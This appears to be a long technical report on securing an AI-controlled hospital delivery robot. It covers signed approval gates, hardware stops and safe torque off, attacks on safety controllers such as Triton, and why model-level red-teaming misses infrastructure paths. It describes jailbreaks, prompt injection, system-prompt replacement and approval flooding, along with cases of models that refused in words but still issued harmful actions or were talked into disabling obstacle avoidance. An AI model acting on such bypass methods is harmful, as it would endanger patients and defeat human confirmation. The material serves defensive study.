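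A second evaluation shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it. The arm may take several seconds to reach the drawer, and someone can step in front of it in that time. The gate can check once more before the lock opens, but the safety checks have to continue while the arm moves.

### When the exact command does more than the person expected

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) describes a failure that can occur even when the approved command is recorded precisely. A developer approves a command that saves a particular piece of work, but the project contains a script that adds other changed files before every save. An AI coding tool then runs the approved command without altering it. In 9 of 20 runs, the command saved a file that the developer hadn't meant to include. Wang set up the script and the file for the experiment, so the result doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

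Wang also built an approval token that records the person, the agent, the session, the tool, its arguments, the scope and the expiry. The token stopped an agent from using an approval meant for another agent or given in a different session. It made no significant difference to the unwanted file, because every recorded field was correct.

The hospital robot would have this weakness if the nurse approved "run delivery routine 7" and somebody then edited the routine. The record could include a hash of the routine, so that any edit would invalidate the approval. A hash wouldn't help if a fault in the cabinet opened every drawer when the robot requested only one. Engineers have to find such a fault by trying the command on the real cabinet.

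### Broad approvals, mistakes, stolen keys and delay

A nurse who is tired of requests may want to approve all deliveries until the end of her shift. The gate would enforce that approval, so the planner could open any drawer. Kodathala and colleagues propose that a standing approval fix every detail except those it explicitly leaves open, and that it limit each open detail, the number of uses and how long the approval lasts. For example, the nurse might approve up to ten openings of cabinet 3 before 18:00, only for patients on her ward.

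A manipulated planner can also split a large request into small ones. If a request for more than five boxes requires a second approver, the planner might request four boxes twice. The gate therefore has to count boxes across requests.

Nurses will sometimes approve the wrong thing, and they are more likely to do so if the planner writes the description they read. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models as approvers and an agent that sent an email the user had requested but secretly added another recipient. All 15 models approved when they read the agent's description and refused when they read one generated from the actual command. The study had no human participants, but the gate can easily avoid this risk by generating the text on the tablet from the record.

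Accurate text doesn't help if the approver has stopped reading it. In simulations with a modelled human approver, flooding the approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even though the system limited how many requests the agent could send.

If somebody steals the nurse's key, the gate can't distinguish the thief's signature from hers. The hospital can keep the key in secure hardware on her phone, require a fingerprint for each signature, and cancel the key when she reports the phone missing. For dangerous drugs, it can also require a second approver, so that a thief needs two keys. But if both people approve on the same tablet, an attacker who controls it may be able to use both keys.

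To save time, AuthGuard-R can check a mission's signature once and then make only the faster checks before each action, though Chepuri and Srivastava report no timings. A short expiry can also cause delay. If the nurse approves while the robot is waiting for a lift, her two-minute approval may expire before the robot reaches the cabinet. The robot should ask for approval when it arrives, which also gives the surroundings less time to change.

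AuthGuard-R's design also allows a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, and returning to a marked safe position.

### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature is evidence that somebody used the nurse's key on this record, but not that she read it. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a passkey, a kind of signing key now on many phones, signs data without displaying it. The nurse sees whatever the page on her phone shows. The signature is also not evidence that the delivery is medically right, and if she chooses the wrong drawer, the gate will open it.

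The gate also depends on the robot's sensor data. If the positioning software places the robot at cabinet 3 when it is at cabinet 4, the gate will accept an approval for cabinet 3 and the robot will open cabinet 4. The hospital could fix an electronic tag to each cabinet and have the gate read it directly, so that a positioning error alone couldn't open the wrong one.

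## Confirmation by hardware: enabling devices, key switches and stops

The signature check, the clock and the list of used approvals are software, so an attacker who takes over the gate's computer can skip them. Enabling devices, key switches and emergency stops can instead work through the separate safety circuit, which can stop a robot even when an attacker controls its main software.

### The three-position enabling device

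Manufacturers often build the enabling device into the teach pendant. Epson's *Enable Switch* explains that the device's electrical contact closes when the operator presses the device to its middle position and opens when the operator releases it or squeezes harder. The arm can move only while the contact is closed.

The third position is there because a person in an emergency may let go of an object or grip it tighter, a point *Operation of enabling switches* quotes from the US robot standard. With a two-position switch, an operator who gripped tighter would keep the arm moving.

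The switch usually sends its signal over two channels. On a Universal Robots arm, the two signals may differ for at most one second, according to Universal Robots' *Three Position Enabling Device*. A longer mismatch indicates a broken wire or a stuck contact. The safety circuit uses these signals to control power to the motors. On one ABB arm, pressing the switch halfway turns the motors on, and releasing it or pushing it fully in turns them off, according to *Enabling device and hold-to-run functionality*.

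If the safety circuit reads the enabling switch without relying on the planner or the motion program, an attacker who controls both still can't move the arm while nobody holds the switch. Once somebody holds it, the arm will follow the attacker's commands like any others. The ABB arm also has a hold-to-run function, which allows motion only while the operator presses another button. This helps against an attacker only if the safety circuit reads that button too, because compromised software could falsely report it as pressed.

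A technician teaching the hospital robot's arm the position of a new drawer should hold an enabling device. The device wouldn't suit deliveries, because a nurse would have to walk beside the robot holding it, so having the robot carry the antibiotics wouldn't save her the trip.

### The mode key

The mode key determines whether someone must hold the enabling device for the arm to move. In automatic mode nobody has to, so an attacker who can switch the robot to that mode removes the confirmation without touching the device.

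A key prevents this if its contacts feed the safety circuit directly and no other input can change the mode. Some robots have other inputs. The ABB YuMi took its mode from software, and a Universal Robots arm can receive its mode from a safety controller over a network. A tester should remove the key and try to change the mode by every other route.

Manual mode also limits the arm's speed, which gives the person holding the switch time to react. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, gives the maximum as 250 millimetres per second. At that speed, the arm takes two seconds to reach a drawer half a metre away, long enough for an attentive technician to let go. But if the main software enforces the limit, an attacker can remove it. OSHA notes that a separate safety function should monitor the speed when safety depends on it.

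The hospital robot makes its deliveries in automatic mode, so staff can't use the key to confirm them. The key is useful during maintenance, when a technician can pocket it to prevent the fleet manager from sending the arm on a job.

### Emergency stop and safe torque off

An emergency stop button also signals the safety circuit, which stops the motors. In many modern robots, the circuit does this through a function called safe torque off. A motor drive turns a motor by switching power transistors on and off in a precise pattern. Safe torque off removes the control voltage those transistors need, as *Safe torque off function* explains, so the drive can't produce torque whatever commands it receives, including any from an attacker who controls the motion program.

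This function also has two channels, and the manufacturer's reliability figures apply only if the installer connects both. The function doesn't make the wiring safe to touch. Schneider Electric warns that mains voltage remains inside, so a technician who opens the drive has to disconnect the supply separately.

How a stop ends is just as important for confirmation. According to SEW-Eurodrive's *Safe Torque Off function*, a drive may restart automatically, depending on its settings, once its safe torque off inputs receive a valid signal again. OSHA describes an accident in which a worker cleaned part of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled that the robot could continue, and the robot struck the worker. An attacker could exploit an automatic restart by leaving a command waiting until somebody releases the stop button. The hospital robot should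 stay still until a person has looked at it and pressed a separate reset button wired to the safety circuit.

A nurse can press the emergency stop if she sees in time that the arm is reaching for the wrong drawer. The hospital could also use safe torque off as part of the gate. The arm's drives would have no torque by default, and the gate's separate computer would enable torque only after a valid approval. The wheels have their own drives, so the robot could still travel. The engineers would wire the gate's contact in series with the emergency stop, so either could cut the torque and neither could override the other.

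This arrangement could help even on a robot like the Unitree G1 EDU, where an attacker can take over the computer that drives the motors. The motor drives would need a safe torque off input that this computer could not control. The arrangement would also leave the arm limp between jobs, so the joints would need brakes.

### Permission to move and approval of a task

Suppose the nurse approves drawer 2 and the gate powers the arm's motors. An attacker who controls the motion program can then send the arm to drawer 5, because the circuit controls only whether the motors have power. The surgeon's pedal on the Raven II had the same weakness.

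Giving each drawer its own lock, controlled by the gate, would solve much of this, because the gate could release drawer 2 and leave drawer 5 locked. The hospital could also wire a button beside each drawer in series with that drawer's lock, so that pressing it would approve only that drawer and no software could imitate the press. The nurse would have to walk to the cabinet every time, which defeats much of the purpose of the robot but may be worthwhile for opioids.

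| Device on the hospital robot | What it does if an attacker controls the main computer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Technician's enabling device | Stops the arm on release, in manual mode | Any movement while the technician holds it |
| Mode key | Keeps the robot in manual mode, if no other input can change the mode | All deliveries, which run in automatic mode |
| Emergency stop | Stops the arm when somebody presses it | Anything that happens before then |
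| Safe torque off, controlled by the gate | Prevents arm movement without an approval | The wrong movement after an approval |
| Lock on each drawer, controlled by the gate | Keeps the other drawers shut | The wrong box in the right drawer |

All five entries assume that the safety circuit and the gate are beyond the attacker's reach.

### Protection against faults and against attackers

Manufacturers certify safety circuits against faults, such as a contact that sticks or a chip that fails. Engineers estimate how often each part fails and add a second channel where one isn't reliable enough. If each of two channels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

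An attacker who can load a new program into the safety circuit can disable both channels at once, which breaks the assumption that they fail independently. The one in a million figure is still correct for worn contacts, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to get the password.

Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, trace part of the problem to how safety and security engineers define risk. Safety engineers multiply the likelihood of a hazard by its severity. Security engineers consider who might attack, what access they have and what the organisation could lose, including its data, its reputation and people's health. The standards in the two fields had developed with very little alignment.

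Gleirscher and colleagues describe one attempt to join safety and security, a technical report called IEC TR 63069. It advises engineers to establish a security perimeter and carry out the safety analysis inside it. This divides the work sensibly, but the safety figures then depend on the perimeter being secure. A hospital that buys a robot with a certified emergency stop should ask the vendor what keeps an intruder away from the safety circuit.

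### Safety controllers that accept new programs

In older machines, the safety circuit consisted of relays and fixed wiring, and changing it meant rewiring it by hand. Many newer machines use a programmable safety controller, also called a safety PLC. It is easier to adapt to a new layout, but an attacker could also reprogram it.

*Three-position enabling switch*, part of a manual for such a controller, shows how much depends on the program. If the controller's self-diagnosis finds an error, the controller cuts motor power whatever the program commands, and the power stays off until somebody resets the controller. But the rule that only the enabling switch permits operation in manual mode is part of the program, and the engineer has to write it. If an attacker deleted that rule, the self-diagnosis might well find nothing wrong, because every component would still be working.

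Something similar was possible on wheeled transport robots made by MiR. MiR's *PSA-007* (2021) acknowledges that robots shipped before June 2020 had default passwords on their safety controllers. An attacker on the robot's internal network could use the password to disable the emergency stop function, a flaw with a severity score of 9.8. Another flaw could give access to that network through the robot's own Wi-Fi.

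NVD's *CVE-2020-10276* describes the lost protection more narrowly, as the automatic stop when an object comes too close, so it is unclear whether the attack would also disable the red button. NVD adds that the robot would still navigate normally, which makes the change hard to notice before an accident. A ward could use the robot for months before anyone stepped into its path and needed the automatic stop.

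Neither advisory mentions a confirmation step. But if the hospital robot's safety controller also enforced the drawer locks or the enabling device, an attacker with the same access could presumably remove those protections too.

Since June 2020, MiR has given each robot a unique password, supplied on a printed sheet. The flaw affects all software versions, and MiR tells owners of older robots to change the password themselves, so a hospital that only installs updates may still have the default password. The hospital also has to store the sheet securely and not in a pocket on the robot.

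Changes to safety settings can't be seen from outside. OSHA recommends comparing checksums, short numbers calculated from the settings, with those from the last inspection. This takes little time and should catch a technician's forgotten change. An attacker who controls the screen could display the old number, as the researchers did with the mode on the ABB pendant, so the inspector should read the checksum with a separate device and test the safety function itself, for example by putting a box in front of the moving robot.

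### Triton and the key left in program mode

The best-known attack on a safety controller happened outside robotics. In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton on Schneider Electric Triconex controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The controllers were meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that the attackers moved from the office network through the control network to the safety system. The US government has attributed the malware to a Russian state research institute.

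Each controller had a physical key switch, and the malware could install itself only with the key in the "program" position, according to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018). The security company Dragos, whose *TRISIS Malware* (2017) describes the investigation, found that staff had left the key there while the plant was running. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) found that an infected controller accepted the attackers' commands whatever the key position, so turning the key back afterwards wouldn't have locked the attackers out.

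The controller was well protected against random errors in a single processor. Three processors ran the same program and voted on every output, and the controller removed any processor that disagreed with the other two. This doesn't help if all three run the attacker's program, because they then produce the same outputs. The fault protection helped in the end only because bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down safely.

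ICS-CERT recommends an alarm at the operator's station whenever the key is in the program position, and the FBI recommends regular checks of the keys. The hospital robot could have one key for its safety controller and another for the gate's computer. The hospital's engineers would keep both keys, and a warning would appear at the nurses' station if somebody left either switch in the program position. Each switch should physically block new programs, because if software merely reads the switch's position, a flaw in that software could let a new program through.

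### Safety messages on shared networks

Many plants connect safety controllers to the ordinary control network because it saves wiring and lets operators see safety data on their usual screens. Dragos warns that an attacker who reaches that network can attack the safety controller directly. A firewall that lets data out but blocks programming commands reduces this risk. Engineers then have to walk to a dedicated workstation to change the safety program, but they should rarely need to do so.

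The hospital robot's safety controller could report its state to the main computer over a one-way link and accept new programs only through a socket behind a locked panel. The fleet manager could still display "emergency stop pressed", but nobody could reprogram the controller from the vendor's cloud.

Safety signals sometimes travel over a shared network. PROFIsafe, a protocol that Universal Robots arms can use, adds a counter and a checksum to each message and sets a time limit for its arrival. If a message is late, missing or damaged, the receiver goes to a safe state. These measures detect faults well, but the checksum doesn't depend on a secret key, so an attacker who can write to the network and knows the protocol could in principle calculate a correct one.

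Blocking the messages would stop the robot, so the more dangerous attack is to forge a signal that everything is safe. The hospital can prevent this by running a separate cable or authenticating the messages cryptographically. Inside a single robot, the cable is usually simpler because the button and the drives are only a metre or two apart.

### When a stop causes harm

An attacker may want the robot to stop. In its analysis of Triton, Dragos considered a plant shutdown the most likely aim of an attack on a safety system, because it requires far less knowledge than causing physical damage. The attacker can trigger the safety function when there is no danger, or make a visible change that leads staff to distrust the system and halt work while they investigate. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* reports that the Triton incident closed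 the plant for several days.

On a ward, anyone can press the red stop button, and an intruder on the network might be able to send a stop message. The stop should remain easy to use, but the hospital should record which input caused each stop, so that staff can tell a visitor's prank from a network attack. It should also keep a manual way to open the cabinet. Frequent false stops are dangerous because somebody will eventually be tempted to bypass the stop circuit.

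Cutting the torque can also injure people or break things. Schneider Electric explains that the motor coasts and the holding brake takes time to engage, so a raised load may need extra measures. ABB's *Typical safety functions* describes a separate safety function for controlling a mechanical brake, such as when a load is hanging from a crane. If the hospital robot is holding glass vials at shoulder height, its arm may sag before the brakes engage. The engineers should measure how far the arm drops with the heaviest box it can carry.

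A walking robot is harder to stop safely because it needs torque to stay upright. If a humanoid loses power beside a bed, it may fall on the patient. Some industrial robots use a monitored stop, which keeps the motors powered and triggers an immediate stop if it detects movement. But a walking robot constantly makes small movements to keep its balance, so designers can't use the monitored stop unchanged.

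One compromise is a timer in the safety controller. When someone presses stop, the main computer gets, say, two seconds to lower the robot to the floor, and then the power goes off regardless. If an attacker controls the main computer, the robot may spend those two seconds doing something else and then fall. A longer delay makes a controlled landing more likely but also gives the attacker more time.

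A remote supervisor has no stop button wired to the robot. If a vendor employee watches ten robots on video from another city, the on-screen stop button only sends a message, which compromised software on the robot can discard. In a safer design, the supervisor's console sends a continuous permission signal, and the robot's safety controller stops the arm when the signal ceases. The safety controller should itself authenticate the signal and reject replayed messages like those that worked on the crane remotes.

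Even then, the supervisor would probably leave the signal on for all ten robots throughout a shift, so the signal would be weak evidence that anyone had approved a particular movement. The hospital could require a member of staff to stand within reach of the robot's own stop button for the short time that the arm is at the medicine cabinet.

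## Why tests of the model do not find these failures

Suppose the hospital robot's vendor reports that the planner refused every harmful request in a safety test. The testers only gave requests to the model and recorded its answers, so the hospital learns nothing about whether someone could bypass confirmation through the maintenance page, a replayed approval or the safety controller's password.

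Much of the research on attacks against AI-controlled robots is equally narrow. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) reviews three common kinds of attack, all of which work through the model. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model no longer refuses it, a backdoor is a trigger hidden inside the model, and a prompt injection is an instruction placed in something the model reads, such as a sign. Gong and colleagues found that research on models and on robots' perception and control had grown faster than research on the cloud services, networks and software supply chains around the robots.

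### What a model-level test sends and scores

Model-level red-teaming means giving a model adversarial inputs and recording whether it produces or refuses harmful outputs. The usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues used it in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), one of the first such studies on robots. Their program, RoboPAIR, uses three language models to attack the one that controls the robot. An attacker model writes a request, the robot's model answers, and a judge model scores the answer from 1 to 10 for harm. The third model, a syntax checker, scores whether the robot could run the answer, because a plan that calls functions the robot doesn't have will do nothing. The attacker model receives the scores and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

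They tried seven harmful actions, five times each, on three systems:

| System | Direct request succeeded | RoboPAIR succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Dolphins, a self-driving model | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with GPT-3.5 | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

Success meant different things in different rows. Dolphins only had to produce a dangerous driving plan, while the Go2 had to carry out the action. The models are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

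All these attempts went through the model, so the rate covers only the route from a typed or spoken request, through the planner, to the motors. On the hospital robot, only the voice request and the nurse's tablet use that route. The rate doesn't measure the other four entry points, whatever its value.

In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who can only speak to the robot, like any other user. They wrote 277 malicious requests and measured how often a request led to a malicious action. On real robot arms controlled by GPT-4 Turbo, about 23% of direct requests worked, compared with an average of 69% for their attacks.

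A more recent attack, Blindfold, disguises the harmful goal as a series of ordinary steps. In *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a model outside the robot to break the goal into steps and add harmless ones as cover. A rule-based program then checked that the robot could perform the steps.

They report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that got past the defences, and a task success rate, which is the share of those attempts that the robot then carried out. In tests on a real robot arm, with a toy standing in for a person, 18 of 20 attempts got past the defences and 12 achieved the harmful result. The attack success rate is therefore 90% and the task success rate 67%, but the robot completed the harmful act in 60% of all attempts. A hospital comparing two vendors' test reports should check which of these figures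 each vendor gives.

The arm's built-in safe mode was on during these trials. It limits speed, acceleration and joint angles, so it allows a slow movement towards the wrong object.

In all three studies, the attacker used only text, speech or images meant for the model. Even a test of a gate can have this limit. The 240 trials of AuthGuard-R, for example, sent injected text to the planner.

### Refusals in chat and refusals on a robot

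A refusal rate measured in a chat window may not hold even for commands that go through the planner. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models five hazardous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, but only 18% to 25% of requests to do the tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, depending on how they issued commands to it.

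Six of the models also controlled a real robot, for 864 trials in total. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused every text request but none of its trials on the robot.

Some of these failures occurred because the models misidentified objects. Two models described a baby doll as a bag of some kind, and a model can't refuse to stab a doll it hasn't recognised. But in simulation, giving the models a list of the objects barely changed the overall refusal rate. The study used only one wording for each task, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other requests.

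The format of the answer may also affect how often a model refuses. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models with 270 harmful instructions for a simulated medical robot. It warns that a model may refuse less often when it has to output structured commands, as most planners do, than when it answers in prose. This warning is based on earlier work with other tasks.

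The hospital should therefore ask for tests in which the model has the same prompt and tools as on the robot and testers score the arm's movements. These tests give a better estimate for the planner's path, but no information about the other paths.

### The weakest path

Suppose an attacker can either talk to the hospital robot's planner or use its maintenance page. The attacker knows which is easier and tries that one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of success on the two paths, the attacker succeeds with probability

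*P* = max(*p*₁, *p*₂)

The numbers below are invented to show how this works:

| Situation | Model path | Maintenance page | Attacker who can only speak to the robot | Attacker who can use either path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| The model refuses every attack | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The page requires a login and an approval | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both improvements | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

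Cutting the chance of a successful attack through the model from 0.3 to 0 does not hinder an attacker who can use the maintenance page. That attacker can still control the robot nine times out of ten, and the vendor could truthfully report a 100% refusal rate.

The improvement still helps, because it stops a visitor who can only speak to the robot. Once the hospital fixes the page, the model becomes the weakest path, and the same improvement cuts the risk from 0.3 to 0.05.

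An attacker might also try both paths. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.93. A perfect model would reduce that only to 0.90.

The maximum applies only to alternative routes, not to barriers that the attacker has to pass one after another. On the planner's path, the attacker must first manipulate the model and then get the gate to accept the command. If the model fails 30% of the time and the gate wrongly accepts 10% of the resulting commands, the chance of passing both is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. This figure is too low if the model also writes the description that the nurse reads.

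### The Reachy Mini study

In *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) attacked one robot through both its model and its settings. The robot, Pollen Robotics' Reachy Mini Lite, is a small social robot with a camera, microphones and a motorised head. Its language model runs in the cloud. An app on a connected computer stores the robot's "personality", which consists mainly of the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives at the start of each session).

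The researchers first wrote eleven prompt injections by hand, with aims such as extracting the system prompt, using tools without permission or getting past safety rules. By their count, none succeeded.

They then changed the personality through the app's management page, which accepted connections from the local network without a login. They did this once from the computer itself and once from another device on the network. Both attempts replaced the system prompt, and the robot answered in French after one and Spanish after the other. The change took under two seconds and survived a restart of the app.

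Zero successes in eleven attempts is weaker evidence for the model than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of eleven failures would be (1 − *p*)¹¹. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 24%. The calculation also assumes that the eleven prompts are a fair sample of what attackers would try. Akingbola and colleagues do not claim that they are, and they note that eleven handwritten prompts cannot replace an automated attack.

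One of the eleven is also hard to score. In response to a prompt, the model saved a false claim that the speaker was an administrator. The researchers saw no unauthorised behaviour in that session, so they didn't count it as a success. If they had, the result would be one success in eleven, and the upper bound on the success rate would be about 36%.

Testers have to repeat their trials on a model because it may give different answers to the same request. The two successes through the settings don't need the same repetition, because a page with no login will keep accepting requests, and an engineer can confirm the flaw by reading the code.

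The comparison is also limited because the injections mostly asked for things the model should refuse, while the replaced prompts changed the language of the robot's answers. The study shows that an outsider could rewrite the instructions, but not that the model would have followed harmful ones. The researchers suggest that an attacker might misuse the camera or the motors, but they didn't test this.

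The Reachy Mini experiment had no confirmation step. On the hospital robot, an attacker with the same access could delete the line in the prompt that tells the planner to ask the nurse, but couldn't remove a separate gate by editing the prompt.

Akingbola and colleagues recommend requiring a login, accepting connections only from the same computer unless the owner chooses otherwise, and telling the operator about every change. They rate the flaw at 6.5 out of 10. The Unitree G1 EDU has a similar flaw, an unauthenticated bridge closer to the motors (CVE-2026-76639).

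### How common the missing login is

The researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to see whether other developers make the same mistake in robot projects built with the same kinds of web tools. They examined 59 projects and judged 12 to be genuine applications, one of which then became unavailable. Ten of the remaining 11 let anyone who could reach them change something without logging in. One of these ten accepted motor commands, and another let a stranger shut down a receptionist robot. The eleventh project was exposed because its web tool accepts outside connections by default.

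The rate is 91%, or 100% counting the eleventh, but it doesn't apply to commercial robots, and how many of those have the flaw is unknown. Hobbyists and students made the projects, and the search covered only public code that used certain tools. The survey is reasonable evidence that these tools make it easy to forget to add a login.

### A guessed PIN and a rate of 85.7%

Failure-First, a research project on the safety of AI-controlled robots, published a similar test on its website. The robot was a PiCar-X, a small hobby car controlled by the model Claude and set up as a companion for a seven-year-old. The testers gave Claude direct commands, asked it to play another character and disguised a drive command as homework. Claude refused every time.

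The car also had a network interface protected by a four-digit PIN, which the testers guessed at the first attempt. They could then read the system prompt and the child's conversations with the robot, and they rebooted the robot, all without involving the model. The reboot took it offline for about 30 seconds.

The test supports the weakest-path argument, but it was small, and Failure-First ran it on its own robot. The post doesn't include the number of prompts the model refused. The testers demonstrated a reboot and access to private data, but they didn't move the car through the interface. They report that movement would have been possible "if motion tools were enabled", but this is an inference. A longer secret unique to each robot and a limit on wrong guesses would have made the interface much harder to enter.

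Failure-First concludes, questionably, that every motor command should provably pass through the AI, because it assumes that the AI is the safety gate. This would close the direct route, but a successful jailbreak would then be enough to open the medicine cabinet. An emergency stop would also have to pass through the model.

In a separate report, Failure-First gives an attack success rate of 85.7% for infrastructure attacks, which it calls "infrastructure-mediated bypass". The experiment didn't attack any robots, so the figure doesn't mean that six out of seven such attacks on robots succeed.

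The researchers wrote ten descriptions of infrastructure attacks, such as taking over a warehouse fleet, and gave them to a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Three runs failed with errors, and the same model graded the replies from the other seven. It marked two as full compliance, three as partial compliance, and one as harmful help framed as harmless, for a total of six out of seven (85.7%).

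The figure therefore measures how often a weak model gave written help with a described attack. If the model had refused all seven, the rate would have been zero, but the PIN on the PiCar-X would have been just as easy to guess. Failure-First acknowledges this in the report's limitations. It also gives a 95% interval of 48.7% to 97.4% and notes that the grader had been only 15% accurate at sorting replies into several categories.

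Neither Failure-First nor Akingbola and colleagues measured how often infrastructure attacks succeed. To do so, researchers would have to choose a representative set of robots, define the attacker's access and try the attacks.

### Failures that belong to both sides

The line between the model and the infrastructure isn't always clear, and some failures cross it.

**An AI module can contain an ordinary software flaw.** The Reachy Mini's model has a tool for remembering facts. The tool's description includes an instruction not to save sensitive data, but the storage program doesn't enforce it. When the researchers called the program directly, without the model, it stored all four forbidden items they tried, including a Wi-Fi password and a health diagnosis. The memory tool is part of the AI module, but the flaw is a missing check in the storage program, so the developers should add the check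 there.

**A manipulated model can misuse its legitimate access.** Robey and colleagues got the Go2 to switch off its obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into things. The robot's designers had given the model a function for doing this, and the researchers manipulated the model into calling it. Requiring a login or a signed message wouldn't have prevented this, because the command came from a program with permission to send it.

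If the hospital robot's planner could change the gate's settings, an attacker could talk it into switching off the confirmation step in the same way. Training the model to refuse would reduce this risk, but removing its access to the settings would eliminate the risk on that path.

**A robot can refuse a request in words and still carry it out.** In the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested, the model's reply had one part for speech and another for actions. In one example, GPT-3.5 apologised and declined to attack a person with a knife, but listed the movement anyway. The arm's control software would act on that list, but a tester who read only the spoken part would count a refusal.

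Both the model and the software are at fault here, because the model produced the movement while refusing in words, and the software accepted it anyway. Zhang and colleagues tried a program that compares the words with the actions. On one model, it lowered the attack's success rate from 36% to 21%, but many contradictory replies still got through. A gate that checks only the action would at least hold any command to open the cabinet.

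The attack that replaced the Reachy Mini's system prompt crosses between the two categories in the opposite direction, because it entered through a web page and took effect in the model's answers. A hospital needs somebody to be responsible for testing for each failure, even if nobody settles which category it belongs to, because a team that tests only the model and a team that tests only the network could both miss the problem with the Go2's off switch.

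### What model tests are still needed for

A gate holds only the actions on its list for human approval. The hospital robot also drives through corridors, hands boxes to people and decides what to do when a patient is in the way. The nurse won't approve each of these actions, so the hospital depends on the planner to handle them safely. Only tests that include the model can show how well the planner does this.

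The model also affects how many mistakes the confirmation step has to catch. A planner that often proposes the wrong drawer gives a busy nurse more chances to approve a mistake. An authorised nurse can also make a harmful request without meaning to.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested this kind of mistake. Each task paired a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, someone asked the robot to put everything that needed cooling in the fridge, but the fridge was for reagents and one item was a *Salmonella* culture. The safe response was to decline and tell a person. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% when the model answered a question in chat to 47% when it controlled a simulated arm.

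The increase came from the three models whose developers publish their weights. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose from 2% to 80%. The other three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, showed no measurable increase. This seems to conflict with the results of Sun and colleagues, who found a large drop in refusals among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different model versions, and neither explains the difference. A hospital shouldn't assume that a result for one model or task holds for another.

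Alt's results also suggest that designers should be wary of letting the model decide when to ask for confirmation. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting, so a rule that pauses the robot whenever the model mentions a danger might have prevented many of them. But in 32% of the unsafe episodes where the model controlled the robot step by step, it never mentioned the hazard. The gate therefore can't rely on the model's warnings, but it can treat them as an extra reason to ask.

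Models also gave way to an insistent operator about twice as often when they controlled a robot as in chat. On a ward, a hurried nurse who insists that a delivery is fine could have the same effect without any bad intent. Testers should include such conversations, as well as harmless tasks, because the safest models in the study sometimes refused harmless tasks too. The study has only eleven tasks, all with a simulated robot, so it is better evidence of which types of failure can occur than of how often they would occur on a ward.

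A test result applies only to the model, prompt and tools that the testers used. The hospital should ask for new tests when the vendor changes any of these. An attacker who rewrites the prompt also makes the result out of date, so the robot should check at start-up that its prompt is still the one that was tested.

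## How a system-level security audit is carried out

Tests of the model cover at most two of the hospital robot's six entry points. A system-level audit examines the whole robot, including its interfaces, accounts, updates and hardware, and looks for any way to open the medicine cabinet without the nurse's approval. It has eight stages:

| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Authorization and scope | A signed agreement on what the auditors may test, when and how |
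| Component inventory | A list of hardware, software versions, accounts, keys and connections |
| Map of command paths | The path graph, with evidence for each connection |
| Threat model | A list of ways to defeat the confirmation step and the access each requires |
| Design and code review | Suspected flaws, and tests that would confirm them |
| Controlled tests | A result and recorded evidence for each test |
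| Severity rating | The order in which to repair the flaws |
| Repair and retest | A record of each fix, the repeated tests and the remaining risks |

### Permission and scope

The hospital can authorize tests on its own robot, but the vendor owns the cloud service that sends the robot its jobs. Other hospitals' robots may use the same servers, so the auditors need the vendor's permission too.

A security test can quickly spread beyond one machine. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool to assess a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a window-cleaning robot. Credentials stored on the lawnmower were identical across the fleet and gave access to a server with 267 connected robots. Credentials for the exoskeleton maker's systems gave access to a support mailbox containing customers' data. Human operators intervened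 when tests reached the vendors' cloud systems.

The hospital should ask the vendor for a separate copy of the cloud service with no other customers' robots or data. The audit agreement should specify who can stop a test, how the auditors handle patient data, and whom they call if they find a flaw dangerous enough to justify taking the robot off the ward that day.

### Inventory and map

The auditors read the vendor's documents, then check them against the robot. They open the case, list every radio and socket, and record network traffic during deliveries, charging and updates. The lawnmower, for example, had a mobile-phone modem whose internet connection bypassed the owner's network controls. A firewall on the ward's Wi-Fi would have no effect on such a modem.

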